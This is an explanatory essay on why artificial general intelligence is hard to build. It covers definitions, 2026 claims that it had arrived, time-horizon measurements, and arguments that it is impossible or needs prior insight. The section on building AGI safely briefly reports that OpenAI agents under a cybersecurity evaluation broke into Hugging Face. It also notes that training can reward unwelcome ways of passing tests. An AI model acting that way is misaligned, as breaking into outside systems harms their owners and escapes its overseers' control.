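# Why building artificial general intelligence is hard, and who should attempt it

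## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and the ways it can be hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program cannot read a contract, but a person can learn both chess and contract reading, and so could AGI. Researchers have tried to build it since the 1950s and still disagree about what stands in the way. Some philosophers and computer scientists think no such machine can exist. Others think its makers must first work out what intelligence is, or that present systems lack some ability that more computing power will not supply. Others expect that enough search and computing power will produce AGI whether or not anyone understands the result. Which view is right affects who, if anyone, should try to build it.

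### A short history

Researchers date the field of artificial intelligence from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers, among them John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months. Early programs proved theorems and played draughts, but larger promises failed. Funders cut back in the mid-1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, periods that researchers call AI winters. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically, fell out of favour early. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what simple networks could not compute, and much of the field turned to hand-written symbolic rules. *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017)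 recounts how other researchers found ways round those limits a decade or so later.

The change came in 2012, when a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games. Larger networks followed, then language models, which learn by predicting text, and in late 2022 ChatGPT brought these to the general public. At first, few people connected these advances with AGI. In 2017, Alpcan and colleagues still described AGI as the dream of a small set of idealists and placed the field "behind the starting line", in need of a large conceptual leap before incremental progress could begin.

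### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. In a language model, the input is text, cut into word-pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the calculation, called parameters, start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeatedly runs the network on a passage, measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After enough text, the predictions become good, and the parameters encode a great deal about grammar, facts and how arguments are structured.

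In a later training stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that is why reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

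Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A computer running at 10^18 FLOPS (operations per second, with a final S) would take between three and four days to do this. Training runs have since become much larger. Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems.

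To train a neural network, its makers need a measure of error and a way to calculate its slope, and they have both for a network of any size. They don't need to know what any parameter does. Training produces a file of billions of numbers, none of which is a rule on its own, so a programmer cannot look up why the model gave a certain answer, as they could in ordinary code. Critics have long called neural networks black boxes. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, contrasts them with search programs, such as the route-finders in map software, which try out possibilities under explicit rules and give answers that a person can verify. Researchers can now interpret some fragments of what a network computes, but far from the whole. People still debate whether AGI needs a theory of intelligence first, largely because engineers can already build so much without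 one.

### Definitions in use

The most common definition of AGI is a machine that can perform a broad range of tasks at a human level, and "AGI" has that meaning below unless a named author means something else. Bennett calls this definition intuitive but centred on humans and hard to quantify. It doesn't specify which tasks count, which people the machine is compared with, or how often it may fail.

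François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, would measure something else: how well a system acquires new skills. On this view a high score on a familiar task may show only that the system has seen many examples of it, and AGI is a system that learns unfamiliar things at least as well as a person does. The idea descends from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments:

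intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so the simplest environments get the most weight. Bennett objects that K depends on the underlying machine, and that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent count as optimal. He prefers to call a system AGI when it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, taking into account the data and energy it uses to adapt.

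OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*, defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than requiring the system to match people, since it must do better than they do, without much supervision. The definition is also looser in one way, because it doesn't count abilities that nobody pays for.

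GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, fares differently under each of these definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers its results. The nearest test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. By Chollet's standard that is close to a pass, at least for small artificial worlds, although ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns against reading even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The same trained model gained 37 points when only the connecting software changed, which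 also lends support to Bennett's argument that success belongs to the program, the machine it runs on and its surroundings taken together.

Astra fails when judged by paid work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including a later version called GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. One research office is a small sample of the economy, but most of its work happens on a computer, where these models should do best. A model that falls short there has probably not overtaken people at most paid work.

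Under the broad definition, whether Astra qualifies depends on how much unevenness "nearly all" allows. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. AGI Society adds that it can be unclear what counts as one system, because a laboratory may have general ability spread over several models when no single model has all of it. In September, OpenAI put forward a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

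### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

Early in the year, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that AI agents able to work through long tasks were "functionally AGI". About two weeks later, a comment in *Nature* made the stronger claim that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved", using the broad definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Both passages appear in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", but Fridman had defined it unusually as an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company. Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. When Astra appeared in September, Huang declared without qualification that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

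AGI Society points out that neither Huang, who sells the chips, nor Brockman, who sells the model, named a definition or a test in his September statement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. By their standard, a system should complete at least eight before anyone treats it as strongly general. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "proto-AGI", arguing that Astra may open an era but had not shown open-ended invention or robust ability across the whole range of real life. The dispute is mostly about where to set the bar for general intelligence, rather than what Astra can do. Marcus and the *Nature* article set it in different places, so their conclusions could differ even if they agreed on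 every test score.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

A measurement that avoids the word altogether is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

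P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. The figure describes the difficulty of a task. It does not give the time the AI spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person would need.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurement for METR on 20 November, adding tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. The human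 times in the new task set are mostly estimates, so the work-week figure is less certain than the upward trend.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own use, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

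METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives reasons for caution in applying such figures to ordinary work. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and are tidier than most jobs, and the people timed resemble new hires more than experienced staff who already know the project. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to an earlier version of the chart because success half the time is no measure of reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data and found that horizons on real work at 80 per cent success were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

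OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar gap. It estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put the task length at which the agents succeed half the time at around two hours, far below a work week. Success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The 46 per cent figure was up from 23 per cent in March. So the critics are right about the current level of ability, and Naam adds that growth at 80 per cent reliability has been much slower since June than the forecasts, but neither set of data shows progress stopping.

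Older claims about what machines cannot do should be read in light of these results. In 2017 Alpcan and colleagues listed natural language understanding among the core unsolved problems. In 2025 Bennett wrote that systems like GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", but a year later Astra was working through environments designed to be unfamiliar. Bennett could fairly reply that Astra is more than a scaled-up GPT-4, and that he had expected progress to come from combining methods.

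### Four senses of "hard"

People who call AGI hard may mean any of four things, and an argument for one of them often does nothing for the others.

People who call AGI hard may mean that it is impossible in principle. Alpcan and colleagues left open whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could ever reach the goals of AGI. If it could not, nobody could build AGI with computers, however much money or skill they had. Such an argument has to rest on logic, physics or the nature of mind, and one working machine would refute it.

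They may instead mean that an idea is missing. On this view, AGI is possible, but nobody knows how to build it, and spending more only scales up the wrong approach. This was the 2017 paper's main claim. Evidence for it would be a particular failure that persists as systems grow, so it is easier to test than the claim that AGI is impossible, but it also goes out of date sooner.

The obstacle may instead be cost. In that case the method is known, or nearly so, and the remaining difficulty is paying for chips, electricity and skilled labour. Alpcan and colleagues also raised this possibility, noting that a brain has some 100 billion neurons and that matching it might take a prohibitive amount of computing. Price trends matter a great deal here, because a cost that falls quickly enough stops being an obstacle.

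Finally, AGI may be hard to build safely. Alignment, making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, is a separate problem from making it capable. Training does not solve it automatically, since a procedure that rewards success on a test also rewards unwelcome ways of succeeding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The time OpenAI staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and grew faster after the incident. This difficulty can increase as the others shrink, because when powerful systems become cheaper to build, more people can make one without being able to control it. Someone can therefore think that AGI is quite easy to build but very hard to build safely, and much of the case for restraint depends on holding both views.

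## The view that it cannot be built

If nobody can build AGI, there is no need to ask what it would cost or who should attempt it. Two recent arguments use mathematics to conclude that it cannot be built, though in different senses. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain a model of the mind good enough to run on a computer. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij accepts that a human-like program is possible in principle, but argues that no practical procedure can find one by learning from examples. Neither argument relies on a soul or anything else outside physics.

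From 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules. He compared early AI successes to climbing a tree to reach the moon. He was also scornful of chess programs, but lost to one in 1967. He was largely right about hand-written rules, which never gave a machine common sense, but neural networks now learn a great deal that nobody has written down.

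The physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thought that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and so are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" (quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*). Many people concluded that computers could never do creative mathematics, but AI has since settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. The usual reply to Penrose is that mathematicians make mistakes, so the theorem does not apply to them, and it does not apply to a machine that makes mistakes either.

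### Why Landgrebe and Smith think no model is possible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed space of possible states. They count the human organism and the natural and social world around it as complex systems, and argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. Since a computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, they conclude that no computer, however fast, will ever reproduce what a mind does. In a University at Buffalo article about their earlier book, they also deny that anyone could engineer a machine to rival even a crow.

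The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic when watching one example of it for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all its possible histories at once. In a sealed bottle of water at rest, every molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle over the long run, so a patient observer of one molecule learns where molecules are in general. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t,

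lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic when the two differ, or when the time average does not converge.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players raise the average so much that it is a poor guide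 to what will happen to any one person.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has the same problem. Engineers use a network's average error on known examples to estimate its error on future cases. The estimate is reliable when both come from the same fixed distribution, in which the same things occur equally often. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life has no such distribution. Conversations create new contexts and speakers change their intentions, so future situations are not a sample from past ones. Low error in training therefore guarantees nothing about later performance.

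This argument has a gap, because a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic are enough to model it completely and even to find a way to profit from it. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, a gain of about 1.25 per cent every two rounds. Or suppose that someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, then tosses the chosen coin for ever. The average over both possibilities is 50 per cent heads, but any single run gives 90 or 10, so this process is also non-ergodic. Anyone who watches twenty tosses can still predict the rest about as well as possible.

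Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. If they are right, non-ergodicity is not what makes those systems impossible to model. The argument depends on a further claim, that minds and their surroundings leave no pattern stable enough to learn, and the formulas do not establish it.

### Two arguments that AGI must be possible

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument that the universal approximation theorem guarantees AGI. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of intermediate calculations can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided that the inputs stay within a bounded range and the network is large enough. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees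 only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They add that real life does not stay within a bounded range, and that there may be no fixed function to approximate. The point about training is correct, but people can discover only by trying whether training finds good parameters in practice.

The other argument comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer (in the strict version, a quantum computer) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is purely physical, but they object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that the simulation would need the brain's Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy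 that determines how it changes over time, and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. Nobody could measure all of that. They argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events, so it would not help anyone forecast an open world.

This last objection concedes too much. An exact simulation of one person's brain, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would talk, learn and solve problems as that person does, which would be enough for AGI. It would not have to forecast the world any better than the person could. Landgrebe and Smith also write that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once they are known, but they claim that nobody can come to know them.

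Landgrebe and Smith have not given an impossibility proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, made this complaint about their original book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He argued that the book showed at most that no existing mathematics can model complex systems, and then treated this as a reason to think that none ever will. Landgrebe and Smith had supported the stronger claim by appealing to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever find the mathematics they lacked.

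### Whether intelligence requires predicting an open world

Rapaport also asks the more damaging question of why AGI would need such a complete model. People do not have one. An emergency doctor cannot predict who will come in during a night shift, and acts on partial knowledge, makes mistakes and corrects some of them. Landgrebe and Smith's book required self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers fall far short of this, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total.

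Requiring success in every possible environment would rule out people as well, and a short proof in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows why. For any finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all possible mixtures of them is its score on its worst task, because one mixture consists of that task alone. Someone who does superbly at 99 tasks and fails completely at the hundredth therefore has a guaranteed score of zero. Any coherent claim that a system is or is not AGI has to specify which tasks count and how often they come up.

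Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They also think that the brain is a physical system, so at least one physical system does this without an adequate mathematical model of the world. They argue that a computer could not do the same because it has only the model that it runs. But that model can include a way of learning on the spot, as GPT-6 Astra showed in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that these environments are small and have fixed rules, and Smith has long granted that machine learning can beat people in such confined settings. Even so, Astra had to discover the rules, which is part of what Smith credits to the brain.

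### Benchmarks, and problems that had no answer to leak

Much of Landgrebe and Smith's essay disputes the evidence from test scores. Test questions leak into models' training data. When researchers hid incorrect answer options, some commercial models could guess what they were, which is hard to explain unless the test was in their training data. AI judges favour long answers and respectable-looking citations. Some companies tried many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

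Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, a correct solution could fail the tests because it did not match a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a function's name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out.

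These flaws made models look worse than they were. The flaws affected about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored much above 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9. Leaks, however, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the score had stopped measuring what people thought it measured, but the audit does not show that the models' real ability was low.

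They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test meant to limit leaks, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release. That number is out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on the test's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Some tasks had checks so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, so the 80 per cent figure may be too high. But those checks were weak from the start, so they cannot by themselves explain a rise of 57 points.

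Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests are no evidence that AGI is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail on material that developers hold back from training and continually renew, because machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this prediction, since their solutions cannot have leaked into the training data. In July 2026, three months before their essay, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the proof had passed a computer check. The training data surely contained related mathematics, so the result does not show that AI can handle every kind of novelty. But leaked answers cannot explain the result, and it is strong evidence against the prediction.

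### The argument that learning a mind is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that a suitable program exists, which Landgrebe and Smith deny, but argue that nobody can find it by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future.

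Let s be a situation, written as a string of n binary digits, and let B be the finite set of possible behaviours. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in it. Dr Ingenia can draw examples, each a situation paired with a behaviour, from a distribution D that describes how people act. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is this: given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

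Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia therefore needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than random guessing.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, as with a completed sudoku. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. For a problem of size n = 100, a quick method that takes n² steps needs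 10,000 of them, while a slow one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A computer running at 10^18 steps per second would take about 40,000 years to finish the slow one.

The proof is a reduction: it turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another that researchers already know to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which, and a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

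Someone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. They would treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response, run the method many times with K equal to k, and test every resulting program on fresh pairs. If a perfect program exists, some run will very probably produce a program that beats chance, and if none exists, no run can. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too.

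Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI people build in the near future will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and is at best a "decoy" that misleads researchers who study the mind. They argue that building one ability at a time would not help, because anyone who could make the parts and assemble them quickly would have a fast way to make the whole.

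### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument uses D in two ways. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the problem description, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case the reduction does not work. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, and computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

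Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The proof does not depend on the data coming from people, so the same steps would show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

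A problem can be hard in general while many particular cases are easy. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, is NP-hard, but a computer solves it quickly when each condition involves only two variables. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar distinction about mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, yet automated provers have settled particular questions, including the Robbins problem in algebra. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

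One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, with pen and paper if necessary, so their behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any algorithm can produce. For example, someone who encrypts messages with a secret key produces text that no learner can predict without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people may use only algorithms close to ones already known, and that learning becomes easier if the data include their written working. In any case, failing to guess a secret key would not make a machine less intelligent than people, since other people cannot guess it either.

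The theorem's low bar creates another difficulty. If a behaviour is a written reply of a few sentences, a random string of letters has almost no chance of making sense, and language models do far better than that in ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this low standard. They could point out that the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so success at any particular size does not refute it. But the situations people face are limited in size, and the theorem does not establish how large n must be before learning becomes impractical.

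Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. To answer it, van Rooij's group would have to define the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and people may never find the right inductive biases for AGI.

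Guerzhoy (2026) objects in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either the usual belief about NP is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The theorem still stands, because it concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked. But van Rooij and colleagues also draw the broader conclusion that there is no way to turn the creation of minds into a procedure, and natural selection looks like a counterexample unless its success was extraordinarily unlikely.

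## The view that its makers must first understand intelligence

Many people have thought that attempts to build AGI will fail until somebody works out what intelligence is. Brains prove that intelligence can exist, but a machine can be possible and still be out of reach for anyone who does not know the principle behind it. A medieval king, for example, could not have bought a radio at any price. Two well-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and David Deutsch, the physicist who argued that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. Both accept that AGI is possible. Language models are a hard case for both of them, because engineers trained these models without a theory of intelligence.

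### A world that cannot explain arithmetic

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines people who evolved the ability to count and add sheep but have no idea how they do it. Nobody has written down the rules of arithmetic. Philosophers record in impressive notation that seven plus six makes thirteen, but they cannot explain why. Experts build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, for numbers up to a hundred, so the calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. The leading experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

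Anyone who knows arithmetic can see why the imaginary engineers can't succeed by listing every sum. The numbers from 0 to 100 make 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, so a team could finish that table. Numbers of up to 20 digits make 10^40 pairs, which no team could type in. A schoolchild can add any of these pairs using a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Yudkowsky notes that a real processor can add large numbers because it treats each one as an ordered string of digits, whereas the imaginary engineers treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no internal structure.

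Since they don't know this, they propose other remedies. Some want to store more facts until the machine develops common sense about numbers. Others want a machine that learns how numbers relate by looking at apples, as children do, or one that reads ordinary language and collects sums from the Web. One person would evolve an adding machine, as nature did, and another would scan a human brain neuron by neuron. A hardware enthusiast expects success when calculators match the brain's computing power, which is predicted for 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Another recommends neural networks, because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". The sceptics do no better. One cites Gödel's theorem, much as Penrose did, to argue that adding two and two must require quantum physics.

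One of the two morals Yudkowsky draws is to be wary of knowledge that one could not regenerate. The calculator merely stores the sentence "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven". If somebody erased that entry, the machine could not work out the answer, while a child who knew how to add could. A student who says that light is waves only because a physicist said so has likewise memorised a sentence and can derive nothing from it.

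Yudkowsky also uses the parable to warn against working around a confusion instead of removing it. By calling arithmetic emergent or unknowable, people can seem to take a position without admitting that they lack an insight a person could have. Every remedy in the parable is a plan for getting addition without finding out what addition is. Yudkowsky compares this to shooting blindfolded at a distant target and concludes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

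That sentence goes further than the parable. Someone who cannot explain why a method should work has little reason to be confident in it. But it may work anyway, and people have often discovered useful techniques long before they could explain them.

### The burglar alarm

Yudkowsky's real example of a removed confusion is the work on graphical models by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. AI researchers wanted programs that could reason about a burglar alarm. If the alarm rings, there has probably been a burglary. If the owner then hears of a small earthquake nearby, there probably hasn't been one. First-order logic, the standard formal logic of mathematics, cannot handle this, because in it a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. Researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics that allowed for exceptions, and kept having to patch them.

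Pearl used probabilities instead, and drew the causes as a graph with one arrow from burglary to alarm and another from earthquake to alarm. Suppose that burglars come on one night in 1,000 and tremors on one night in 10,000, independently, and that the alarm always rings for either and never otherwise. It then rings with probability 0.001 + 0.0001 − 0.0000001 = 0.0010999, so

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.001 / 0.0010999 ≈ 0.91

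P(burglary | alarm and earthquake) = 0.001

Once the owner knows about the earthquake, which would have set off the alarm anyway, the ringing is no longer evidence of a burglar, and the probability of a burglary falls back to what it is on any other night. Nobody has to write a special exception for earthquakes. The graph also saves storage. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion entries, but the graph needs at most 240 numbers if each fact depends directly on at most three others.

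Anyone who understands the graph can work out answers to questions that nobody listed in advance, which is what Yudkowsky means by regenerating knowledge. The example makes a good case for insight, but it covers only one kind of reasoning, and engineers later arrived at language models in a different way.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2008

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) applies the argument to AI. It begins with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it cannot be what makes the networks work. He then lists five plans for building AI without understanding it: running neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, loading in enough common-sense facts, duplicating a brain, and repeating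 evolution. He compares people with such plans to alchemists, who memorised what acids do and thought the philosopher's stone was merely difficult to make, without realising that they lacked chemistry.

This time Yudkowsky grants that duplicating the brain and repeating evolution would both work eventually, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He separately objects that people who built an AI without understanding it could not predict that it would do anything good. In 2008 he therefore believed that builders need understanding for two separate reasons, to create a mind with a practical amount of resources and to control it afterwards.

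The economist Robin Hanson, who was then debating Yudkowsky, replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether people will find them soon.

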